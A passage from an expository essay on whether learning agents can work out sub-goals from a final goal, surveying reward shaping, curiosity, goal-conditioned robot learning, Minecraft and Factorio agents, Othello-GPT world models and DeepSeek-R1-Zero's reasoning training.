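The total extra reward depends only on the starting state, so every course of action from that state gets the same amount and the best one stays the best. If the task can end, the designers have to set the potential to zero at the end. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form will change the best behaviour in some environment.

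This method, called potential-based reward shaping, relies on the designers' knowledge, in this case that steel comes after ore and before wire. Poor potentials don't change which behaviour is best, but they can make the agent slower to find it. The ideal potential of a state is the total reward the agent could earn from there, which designers would know only if they had already solved the problem.

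Curiosity rewards need much less knowledge. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching situations it had failed to predict. As the agent got better at predicting a place, the reward there faded and it moved on. With no other reward, it learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. The next year, Yuri Burda and colleagues used a related method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player must do many things correctly before scoring.

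Neither method tells the agent which steps lead to the goal. The designers assume only that unfamiliar situations are worth visiting. This can be a serious mistake, because a curious agent may spend its time watching something that stays unpredictable, such as a television showing random noise.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), where they ignored the goal during the search. They bred small neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, the networks that got closest to the exit had offspring. In novelty search, the networks that did something different had offspring, and they measured the difference by

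novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ distance(*x*, *μᵢ*)

where *x* is the place where the robot finished and *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are the nearest places where others had finished. In a maze with many dead ends near the exit, rewarding closeness found a way through in only 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search succeeded in 39.

Lehman and Stanley argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble it, so a search that rewards resemblance to the goal will discard them. The Gem clip fits this well, because someone who judged early wire by its ability to hold papers together would have thrown it away. But the argument is about searches that have no information about how the steps connect. A planner that can predict what smelting does will still fetch ore, even though ore doesn't resemble a clip either.

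Novelty search also contains some of the designers' knowledge, because they decide what counts as different. Comparing robots by their final positions was sensible for a maze. In a steelworks, looking for new materials would be much more useful than looking for new colours of smoke, but knowing that requires some knowledge of steel. The maze's outer wall also helped by limiting where robots could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened it, robots could keep finding new places outside for ever, and both methods nearly always failed.

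### A robot arm with one goal and no reward

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm only one thing to aim at, an observation of the finished state, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin. They gave it no score, milestone rewards, curiosity rewards, demonstrations or easier goals to practise on.

Their method is a small change to an existing one called contrastive reinforcement learning. It learns two functions: φ, which turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and ψ, which does the same for a possible future state. The product of the two lists estimates how much more likely the future state *g* becomes if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

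φ(*s*, *a*) · ψ(*g*) ≈ log *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) − log *p*(*g*)

Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent makes an attempt at the goal, and the program stores everything that happened.
2. The program picks a stored state and action, along with a state that came later in the same attempt. It adjusts φ and ψ to make their product high for this pair and low for pairs that it has matched at random.
3. It adjusts the agent to prefer actions with a high product, using many of the stored states as goals.

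The agent can learn which actions lead where before it has ever succeeded, because even a failed attempt reaches some state. Designers would normally ask it to attempt goals of varying difficulty in the first step, but Liu and colleagues asked only for the final goal every time. They had expected this to work badly, because the estimates for a state the agent has never reached should be meaningless and nothing in the method encourages exploration.

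It worked on all four of their tasks. They also ran an agent that acted at random, to see how hard the tasks were.

| Task | Average attempts before first success | Successes by the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 | 0 in 600,000 attempts |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 | 0 in 600,000 attempts |
| Put a peg in a hole | 15,895 | 0 in 600,000 attempts |
| Get through a spiral maze | 11,724 | 0 in 400,000 attempts |

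Long before its first success, the arm learned to move its hand around, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things that didn't help, such as punching the lid to flip it over. In one run of the block task, it learned to push the block against the wall and flick it across, and in another, it learned to pick the block up gently. After dropping the peg, a trained arm could bend down and grasp it again.

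The single goal worked better than a set of human-chosen goals ranging from easy to hard. It also beat a method that proposes its own halfway points, and a standard algorithm with a detailed reward written for each task. This result counts against the view that designers have to supply the sub-goals, since supplying them made the arm perform worse.

Liu and colleagues said they had no theory of why it worked, but they ruled out the explanation that the agent was just specialising in one goal. If it were, using only that goal in the third step should have helped, but it made things worse. They also found that the two separate lists of numbers were essential. When they replaced the lists with one large network that took in the state, action and goal together, the agent no longer explored effectively.

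The designers still made some useful choices. They picked a small simulated world that they could reset after every attempt, and the arm already had a gripper. A description of the finished state also gives more information than a score, because it specifies where the block should be. "Make as many clips as possible" doesn't describe a particular state, so someone would have to choose one, perhaps a full box of clips on a table.

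### Why the arm explores

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) supplied much of the missing theory in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They proved, under an assumption about how well φ has learned to match the average future, that the agent behaves as if it were earning a reward of ψ(*s*) · ψ(*g*) in each state *s*, which measures how similar the state looks to the goal given what the agent has learned so far.

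At first nearly every state looks like the goal, because the agent hasn't learned to tell them apart. When it visits a region and the goal isn't there, training makes that region look less like the goal, so the agent moves on to places it hasn't ruled out. Once it finds the goal, training makes the states along the successful path look more like the goal, and the agent follows the same path again. R-MAX, an older algorithm, explores similarly, by assuming that every unfamiliar state gives the maximum reward until it learns otherwise.

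To test this, Bastankhah and colleagues tampered with the similarities in a maze of four rooms. When they made one patch of floor look exactly like the goal, the agent kept making detours to it, even on attempts when it reached the real goal. When they made a whole room look like the opposite of the goal, the agent found a route around it. They got the same pattern of exploration in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle using a table with a short list of numbers for each state instead of a neural network. With a table that stored each similarity separately, the agent needed about a hundred times as many attempts.

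This explanation makes the arm's progress look less like reasoning about means. STRIPS fetches the box because it has inferred that it needs something to stand on, whereas the arm pushes the block around because it has learned that positions with the block untouched are not the goal. The arm reaches the necessary intermediate states by first eliminating others, possibly a great many. Bastankhah and colleagues say the method could have to search every state in the worst case, although this didn't happen in their experiments, and they have no guarantee of how many attempts it needs.

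One of their results differed from that of Liu and colleagues. When Liu's team gave a maze agent an impossible goal, the agent headed towards it, got stuck and saw little of the maze. In the table version, an agent with an imaginary goal explored all four rooms. This kind of exploration may therefore depend on details of the learner that nobody has fully worked out.

### From one block to a tower

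Later work applied the method to larger problems. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) report that making the networks much deeper, up to 1,024 layers, improved performance between 2 and 50 times. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that groups of agents with a shared goal could learn to coordinate in settings where other methods never succeeded.

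Long chains remained difficult. Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2025) created *BuilderBench*, a set of 51 tasks in which a simulated robot arm builds with cubes. They trained seven algorithms from scratch on tasks with up to four cubes, and none succeeded on the harder ones.

Some of the tasks are good tests of unstated sub-goals. In one, the instructions give positions for three cubes, but five are available. The three will stay up only if the robot uses the other two as counterweights, which the instructions don't mention. In another, two cubes have to rest side by side on a single cube. They fall off unless the robot first turns the bottom cube by about 45 degrees, so that its diagonal, which is longer than its sides, supports them.

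Park, Son and colleagues (2026) made considerable progress on building towers in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*. Without rewards or demonstrations, their agent learned to stack eight cubes when it could apply forces to them directly, and five when it had to use a gripper. The curiosity methods of Pathak and Burda had no successes in a billion steps.

The new method treats each state as a point on a sphere and places waypoints along a curve between the present state and the goal. It estimates how many waypoints are needed, then aims for the furthest one that the agent can probably reach. The method uses fewer waypoints as the tower nears completion. Versions with a fixed number made little progress on the eight-cube tower.

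No designer chose these waypoints, which are sub-goals, although Park and colleagues did choose a general way of generating them, much as AlphaZero's designers chose tree search. The waypoints are fairly strong evidence against the view that people must specify each sub-goal. They are weaker evidence that a learner could run a supply chain, because adding the eighth cube to a tower is a lot like adding the seventh, whereas smelting isn't much like drawing wire. The tests that kept one fixed goal throughout training also used mazes, not the towers. All the experiments were in simulation, where the agent had exact information about the state and could practise as much as it needed.

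A mistake during practice does more harm when it ends the attempt. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies a flaw in how the standard contrastive method handles such cases. The method learns from the states that came after an action, but doesn't account for the future the agent loses when an attempt ends in failure. It can therefore reinforce unsafe actions. For example, it could favor a shortcut that sometimes wrecks the furnace because of the times the shortcut worked. A corrected version also uses whether the attempt ended in failure, and it improved survival across twelve simulated robot tasks. But the agent gets that information only by failing, so it would have to wreck some furnaces before it learned to avoid the shortcut.

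## Mining and smelting in Minecraft and Factorio

The video games Minecraft and Factorio resemble a supply chain more than building a tower of cubes does, because a player has to gather raw materials, mine ore, smelt it and make tools in the right order. Researchers have had AI systems play both games, and the results come closer than any others so far to testing the paperclip dispute.

A Minecraft player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world of blocks. The task that researchers have studied most is getting a diamond, and the usual route passes through twelve items:

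1. Log, from chopping a tree
2. Planks, from logs
3. Sticks, from planks
4. Crafting table, from planks
5. Wooden pickaxe, from planks and sticks
6. Cobblestone, which the player mines with the wooden pickaxe
7. Stone pickaxe, from three cobblestones and two sticks
8. Iron ore, which the player mines with the stone pickaxe
9. Furnace, from eight cobblestones
10. Iron ingot, from smelting ore in the furnace
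11. Iron pickaxe, from three ingots and two sticks
12. Diamond, which the player mines with the iron pickaxe, deep underground

A player can sometimes skip smelting, because chests in the game may contain iron ingots, and anyone who finds three doesn't need a furnace. The furnace is therefore not a landmark in the planning sense, just as steel isn't one for a clip maker who can buy wire. But chests are rare, so an agent has to learn to smelt to get diamonds reliably.

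### Early attempts with human help

The MineRL competitions asked entrants to train an agent to get a diamond with limited practice. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) offered them over 60 million examples of what human players did in particular situations. The agents also earned points for getting each of the twelve items. Even with this help, no team got a diamond, according to the organisers' *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

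The organisers set the same task again the next year. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) says that the task called for efficient exploration, a head start from human play, or reward shaping. In 2021 the organisers added an easier track that allowed any method, including hand-written scripts. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants in this track got a diamond. Kruel could fairly have claimed this as support, since the rules let people write the steps into the program themselves.

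Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, looked for know-how on the internet, where people had posted an enormous amount of Minecraft video. A video shows what happened but not which keys the player pressed, so the team, most of them at OpenAI, worked in stages:

1. They paid people to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement.
2. They trained a network on these recordings to work out the player's action from the images before and after it.
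3. They used this network to label the internet videos with actions.
4. They trained a second network to imitate the labelled play.
5. They improved the imitator by reinforcement learning, with milestone rewards for the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The finished agent made a diamond pickaxe in about 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games. The designers chose its sub-goals, and it learned much of its know-how from videos of people playing. Baker and colleagues thought that an agent could not learn such difficult tasks from scratch by reinforcement learning.

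In *Voyager* (2023), Guanzhi Wang and co-authors let the language model GPT-4 choose the tasks. One copy of the model proposed the next task based on the agent's surroundings and inventory. A second copy wrote a program to do it, and a third checked the result and suggested corrections. The agent stored successful programs in a library for later use. It made iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one.

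Voyager received no reward for making a furnace, but it was given more than a final goal. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which adds vision to Voyager, notes that the prompt for proposing tasks focuses on collecting resources from wood up to diamond. Voyager's programs also used Mineflayer, a library of ready-made commands for controlling a Minecraft character, so the model never had to learn how to walk or swing a pickaxe.

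### DreamerV3 and what "from scratch" means

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, which they call the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human data or a curriculum. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025. DreamerV3 learns to predict the game and then trains inside its own predictions:

1. The agent plays, and the program stores the images, actions and rewards.
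2. A world model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code from the earlier ones and the agent's actions. It also learns to predict the reward and to redraw the image from the code.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the world model generates what would happen over the next 15 steps, with the agent choosing the actions.
4. A network called the critic estimates how much reward would come after those 15 steps.
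5. Training adjusts the agent to favour actions that lead to more reward than the critic expected.

Fifteen steps is less than a second of play, so the critic's estimates have to connect what the agent does now with anything further off. The agent tries to maximise the total

*R* = Σ γ*ᵏr*ₖ

where *r*ₖ is the reward *k* steps from now and γ, the discount factor, is 0.997.

Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents for 100 million steps each. At twenty steps a second, this is about 58 days of continuous play, although the paper gives a figure of about 100. All ten agents found at least one diamond during training, while none of the agents trained with three other well-known algorithms did. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 still found a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of its games. Experienced human players take about twenty minutes to find one.

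DreamerV3 had no human play to copy, so this is good evidence that an agent can learn know-how from its own trials. In tests on 14 other tasks, the team found that most of its performance depended on learning to reconstruct the images rather than to predict rewards. So even DreamerV3 did not learn mainly from reward, which fits Silver and colleagues' point that an agent can also learn by predicting what it will observe.

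The evidence about sub-goals is much weaker, because DreamerV3 was rewarded for steps on a route that people had already worked out. It earned one point for the first of each of the twelve items in a game, and a diamond was worth the same as a plank. The paper calls these rewards sparse, and they are infrequent, but each one still marks a step towards the diamond.

The discount factor shows how much the agent must have relied on these points. A reward one minute away is 1,200 steps in the future, so it counts for 0.997¹²⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent of its value. A diamond twenty minutes away counts for

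0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³²

With this setting, a point for the diamond alone would have been useless at the start of the game, because the gain from chopping a tree would have been too small for a neural network to learn from. A perfect maximiser with no other rewards would still chop the tree, since a tiny gain is better than none.

The milestones still left the agent some things to work out. It earned a point for its first cobblestone but needed eleven, three for the pickaxe and eight for the furnace, so it had to learn to collect the other ten without immediate reward. It also had to place the crafting table and the furnace on the ground before using them. The need to stay alive was partly left for the agent to work out, since death ended the game, but the designers also took away a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it lost.

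Hafner and colleagues changed the game as well:

- **Breaking blocks.** Players normally hold down a button until a block breaks. Following earlier researchers, the team made this easier, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random keeps letting go.
- **Crafting.** The agent made each item with a single command instead of dragging ingredients around a menu.
- **Information.** Besides a small image, the agent received an exact count of everything it was carrying and a record of the most it had carried so far, which told it which milestones it had reached.
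- **Ending the game.** The original version of the task often ended when the agent broke the diamond ore, before it could pick up the diamond. The team let the game continue.

The first change, making blocks break faster, still leaves the agent to work out what to make, but it removes an obstacle that could have stopped the agent from learning anything. Without the change, chopping a log by hand takes about three seconds, or 60 steps. An agent that keeps the button down with probability ½ at each step would hold it for all 60 with probability (½)⁶⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion. The agent would therefore face the familiar problem of sparse reward before it had its first piece of wood.

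### Dreamer 4 and the value of a list

A steelworks couldn't let a half-trained agent practise for two months, and Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) had a similar concern about robots. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, they therefore trained Dreamer 4 entirely on recordings. They used 2,541 hours of play by OpenAI's paid players, about a hundredth as much video as OpenAI had collected from the internet. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from the recordings, then learned to imitate the players, and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It first played the real game in the test, where it had to use the ordinary mouse, keyboard and menus.

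Most of the world model's knowledge could come from video alone. When the team supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of the video, the model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as a model trained with all of the actions. This gives some hope that a machine could learn about furnaces by watching people use them.

Dreamer 4 got a diamond in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long games, with a good deal of guidance. The designers labelled 20 kinds of task in the recordings, such as mining iron ore, and trained the agent to do whichever one they named. In the test they gave it a fixed series of 25 instructions, each naming an item or action and a quantity, starting with ten logs and twenty planks and ending with the diamond.

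The team's comparisons show how much the list was worth. The figures are the percentage of games in which each agent obtained the item:

| Agent | Followed the list? | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator trained from scratch | No | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitator trained from scratch | Yes | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitator built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images | Yes | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
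| Imitator built on the world model | No | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Imitator built on the world model | Yes | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, with practice inside the world model | Yes | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

With the same world model, an agent trained to imitate human players made an iron pickaxe in 16.9 per cent of games when it followed the list of sub-goals, and in 0.1 per cent without the list. This is weaker support for designing in the sub-goals than it seems, because the agents without the list had no final goal either. They played as people in the recordings tended to play, and those people weren't always after diamonds. A fairer test of whether an agent can work out the sub-goals itself would give it the single instruction "mine diamond", but the comparison doesn't include such an agent.

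The table also shows that a list of instructions isn't enough. The imitator trained from scratch had all 25 instructions but almost never made an iron pickaxe, because it hadn't learned to carry them out. The list didn't have to include every step, though. It includes making a furnace and then making iron ingots, but not placing the furnace on the ground or adding fuel. Dreamer 4 had learned those steps from the recordings.

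### Language models with only a final goal

A more recent experiment came much closer to giving the AI only a final goal. *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft*, a report on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, describes four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Their only instruction was to kill the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, by any means available to an ordinary player. They did it in 27 hours and 14 minutes.

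Killing the dragon takes a much longer series of steps than getting a diamond. A player has to build a portal to an underworld called the Nether, collect materials there, combine them into objects that point towards a hidden fortress, and use more of those objects to open a second portal inside it. Within ten minutes, the agents had divided the early work among themselves over the game's chat. One looked for food and wool, one dug for diamonds, one prepared the portal, and the fourth smelted iron and made tools, although nobody had told the agents to smelt anything.

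The agents also had to solve problems they hadn't planned for. When one agent drowned while carrying all twelve objects needed to find the fortress, it sent its position to another, which recovered the most important ones shortly before they would have disappeared. The last fight took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, so the agents piled up dirt to reach the crystals and broke them by hand.

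If the account is accurate, it is the clearest case so far of agents deriving a long series of sub-goals from a final goal alone. But the account describes one successful run on the game's easy setting. Like Voyager, the agents acted through Mineflayer, and they received coordinates and lists of objects as text instead of images. Minecraft players have also written many guides to killing the dragon, so the agents may have recalled the steps rather than worked them out.

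An agent that knows the steps may not return to them after a setback. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports on a 141-hour Minecraft test by the evaluation company Vals AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier system in that test. Then an exploding monster destroyed its bed and the chest holding its late-game equipment, and it spent several hours doing little except growing potatoes. Vals AI said the model appeared defeated, but losing track of what to rebuild first could also explain the behaviour.

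### An open instruction in Factorio

In Factorio, the player begins by mining and smelting by hand, then builds drills, furnaces, conveyor belts and assembling machines to do the work, and can eventually launch a rocket. Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) estimate in *Factorio Learning Environment* that one rocket launch takes about ten million units of raw material. They tested six language models, which played by writing short Python programs.

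In the open version of the test, the models were told to "build the largest factory possible" and had 5,000 turns to build whatever they chose. The score was the total value of everything they produced, with items that take more steps to make priced higher. Nobody listed the sub-goals, although this pricing favours complex products and each model received a guide to the commands with examples of common building patterns.

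Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a median score of 293,206 over eight runs, against 54,998 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude was the only model that consistently spent resources on research, an unstated sub-goal that earns nothing at first but unlocks better equipment. After about 3,000 turns it started using electric mining drills, and its score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. None of the models managed to automate complicated products such as electronic circuits.

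In the second version, the models had all the parts they needed and a specific target, such as producing 16 gear wheels a minute. There were 24 such tasks, and Hopkins and colleagues expanded them to 33 for the version they published at the NeurIPS conference. The success rates in the original set were low:

| Model | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.1 |
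| Gemini 2 Flash | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 5.2 |

Some models did worse at choosing sub-goals than at reaching them. Gemini and DeepSeek could build simple automated production when told what to produce, but they rarely tried to when told only to build a large factory, even though every automatic drill would have raised the score. In one open run, Gemini made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over about 100 turns. This counts against the assumption that a system able to carry out a step will do so whenever its goal calls for it.

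Many other failures had to do with know-how. The models put machines too close together to connect them, or pointed the loading arms the wrong way. When a factory stopped working, they tended to check each machine separately and overlook mistakes in how the machines fitted together. GPT-4o once repeated a faulty command for 78 turns in a row, getting the same error message each time.

The project's website, *Factorio Learning Environment*, reports tests of newer models, the strongest available in September 2025. They were the first to complete some of the harder half of the specific tasks, but many of them met the target by carrying materials between machines themselves or storing them in chests, instead of building belts. The testers made this harder by leaving each factory alone for a minute before measuring its output, and noted that higher targets would make hauling by hand impractical.

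The testers see the hauling as a shortcut past the real problem, and for their purposes it is, but it is a sensible way to reach the goal. A conveyor belt is worth building only if the factory has to make enough, just as a steel mill is worth building only for an enormous order of paperclips. The target didn't require a belt, so the models had no reason to make building one a sub-goal.

A year later, the programmer Ryan Madden described a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol launched the rocket after 13.5 hours of game time, with the hostile creatures switched off (*GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio*, 2026). The model played through a Python library that enforced the limits a human player faces, such as how far the character can reach. Hopkins and colleagues hadn't been sure that even a person could launch a rocket in a reasonable time by writing programs.

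GPT-5.6 Sol failed to connect some of the later parts of its factory, so it repeatedly carried supplies between them instead. Madden had planned to stop the run much earlier but continued because the model was doing so well. His previous attempts with GPT-5.5 had gone worse because that model did not use conveyor belts at all. Madden reported this single run on his own blog, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, but it does show that the failures of 2025 did not reflect a permanent limit on what language models can do.

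### Who supplied what

| System | Who supplied the sub-goals | Who supplied the know-how | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL entrants, 2019 | The organisers, through points for twelve items | Human players, plus limited practice | No diamond |
| Video PreTraining | The designers, through milestone rewards | People in videos, plus practice | Diamond pickaxe in about 2.5% of games |
| Voyager | GPT-4, with a prompt that pointed it towards diamond | Pretraining, ready-made commands and its own stored programs | Diamond tool in 1 of 3 runs |
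| DreamerV3 | The designers, through points for twelve items | Its own practice, in an easier version of the game | Diamond in all 10 training runs, but only 0.4% of games |
| Dreamer 4 | The designers, through 25 instructions | Recorded human play, plus practice inside its world model | Diamond in 0.7% of games |
| Gemini 4 Argon, four agents | The agents, from the goal of killing the dragon | Pretraining, ready-made commands and experience during the run | Killed the dragon in the one reported run |
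| GPT-6 Astra | Tom's Hardware doesn't say | Pretraining and experience during the run | Late-game equipment, which it then lost |
| Six language models in Factorio, 2025 | The models, from "build the largest factory possible" | Pretraining, plus a guide with examples | Simple automation; no complex products |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Factorio | The model, helped by the game's own research tree | Pretraining, a library of commands and experience during the run | Launched a rocket in one run |

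DreamerV3 is the only system in the table that learned without human play or pretraining, and people chose its milestones. The systems that chose their own sub-goals were all language models, already trained on text containing a great deal of human knowledge. So none of these experiments shows an agent starting with only a final goal and both working out the sub-goals and learning how to achieve them by itself.

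### What the games leave out

Both games have a fixed list of recipes, with more than 350 in Minecraft. If someone entered them all into a planner like STRIPS, it could work out the steps to get a diamond almost at once, and the remaining difficulty would be finding the materials and handling the tools. In real steelmaking, people are still discovering better recipes, so even an agent that knew every existing one might have to invent another to fill an unusually large order.

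Mistakes also do little lasting harm in these games. DreamerV3 could start another game whenever it died, and the four Gemini agents died 605 times during their successful run. They lost valuable equipment in some of those deaths, but they always came back. In a real paperclip project, a furnace explosion could kill people and end the project.

Neither game really tests the choice between making something and buying it. Minecraft has villagers who trade, but the usual steps to a diamond don't involve them. Factorio has no suppliers, and the prices in Hopkins and colleagues' test are used only to calculate the score. An agent in these games therefore nearly always has to mine, whereas most paperclip makers would do better to buy wire.

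The equipment is also unrealistically durable. Minecraft pickaxes wear out, but furnaces don't, and Factorio's machines keep running as long as they have power and materials and nothing attacks them. Every piece of iron ore also smelts into the same iron, so an agent never has to suspect that the ore contains copper.

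## Language models: knowledge nobody specified, and what they do with a bare goal

The language models that played Minecraft and Factorio started by learning to predict text. In this pretraining, a network reads the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log *p*(the token that came next)

Suppose a passage says that a wire cracked because the scrap contained too much copper. A network that gave the word "copper" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 on that word, compared with 0.7 for a network that gave it 0.5. Knowing some metallurgy therefore lowers the network's loss, as does knowing grammar or freight rates, even though nobody asked it to learn these things.

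This explains how a network could learn that "copper" often appears near "cracked", but it doesn't show that the network learns anything more organised than which words go together. Researchers have studied that question most closely with a board game.

### A board that nobody described

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data recorded each move as one of 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can put a disc. It didn't include the board, the rules or any information about which squares were next to each other.

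After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice of next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for the untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the team trained another copy without games that began with one of the possible openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02 per cent.

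To play legally, a person would need to know the colour of each disc, and a list of moves doesn't show this directly because discs keep changing sides. Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the network as follows:

1. They ran games through Othello-GPT and recorded the numbers inside it after each move.
2. They trained a second, much smaller network, known as a probe, to work out from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white.
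3. They tested the probe on new positions. At the best layer it was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, against about 26 per cent when they probed an untrained network.
4. They altered the numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let Othello-GPT choose a move.

The last step is the most important, because a probe can find information that a network never uses. If *x* is the list of numbers, each small alteration was

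*x*′ = *x* − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the altered board)

where α sets the size of the change. The team had to repeat this layer by layer, because later layers partly restored the original disc. Othello-GPT's predictions then shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using the board to choose them.

A simpler probe, which could only take weighted sums of the numbers, was wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. Neel Nanda and his co-authors found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so its label for a black disc changes every turn. With these labels, weighted sums worked well, and simple addition was enough to change the network's moves. This representation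 suits Othello because the rules are the same for both players, but no designer had suggested it.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### How well the model hangs together

Later researchers have mostly accepted that Othello-GPT represents the board internally, but have argued about the quality of that representation. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a LessWrong report, examined individual parts of the network and concluded that the network works out the board with many narrow rules, each covering a few squares in one direction. The report found no general rule for trapping discs.

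In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and co-authors trained a similar network on the turns that New York taxis took, then asked it for directions. Its routes were nearly always valid, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist. When they closed 1 per cent of the streets, its success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent, because it could not reliably find detours.

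They also found that Othello networks trained on random games represented the board more coherently than networks trained on championship games. Li and colleagues' championship network made illegal choices 5.17 per cent of the time, although it had only about 110,000 games to learn from. Experts avoid bad positions, so their games leave out much of what can happen. The same may be true of writing about steel. A textbook describes furnaces that work and a few famous failures, so a model trained on it might run a normal melt well but do badly with an unusual load of scrap. Richens and colleagues' theorem leaves open the possibility that an agent can handle ordinary requests well without an accurate model of everything else, and the taxi network is a practical example.

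### Whose know-how is it?

The text that language models train on contains most of what a clip maker needs to know about mining, smelting and drawing wire. Both sides of the disagreement over whether an AI will work out its own sub-goals can cite this as support.

On one reading, the system acquired its know-how without anyone specifying it. Lenat's staff spent decades entering common sense into Cyc by hand, whereas a general learning procedure now extracts far more from documents written for human readers. This counts heavily against Kruel's claim that designers have to define how to achieve a goal.

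On the other reading, people supplied the know-how. Metallurgists ran furnaces, ruined some steel and recorded why, so the model started with the results of centuries of human trials. This makes language models poor evidence for Silver and colleagues' conjecture that an agent could gain such abilities by pursuing a reward through its own experience.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Kruel was discussing what designers must do, and they now have to do very little for anything people have written about at length. But the second reading matters when the know-how isn't in the text. Frohman wouldn't let a reporter photograph one of his machines, and perhaps nobody has written down how a furnace operator can tell when something sounds wrong. A model would have to learn these things by trial, like any other learner.

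Like the guides to Minecraft, the text a language model learns from contains sub-goals as well as know-how, so a model that proposes buying wire may only be recalling a plan rather than working one out. For an ordinary order of paperclips, the result is the same either way. The difference would show if the order were so large that nobody had ever written a plan for it.

Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that learning from human text also affects what language models aim at. They write that these models reason well but don't appear to be maximisers of any kind, and that it is hard to imagine one counting and recounting its paperclips until it has consumed the world. They attribute this to the models' imitating human text. But they warn that newer models go through a further stage of training that rewards correct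 answers, as AlphaZero's training rewarded wins, and that this might make the models less like people.

### A reward for correct answers

The best-known experiment with this further stage is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), there were two kinds of reward, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The training goes roughly like this:

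1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program scores each one.
3. The program compares each score with the others: advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group.
4. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem. The 4 correct ones score 1 and the rest score 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

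As training went on, R1-Zero's answers became longer and more accurate. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model also began to go back over its own work, often after writing "wait". DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment". Checking earned no reward in itself, so it looks like a sub-goal of answering correctly that the model found on its own.

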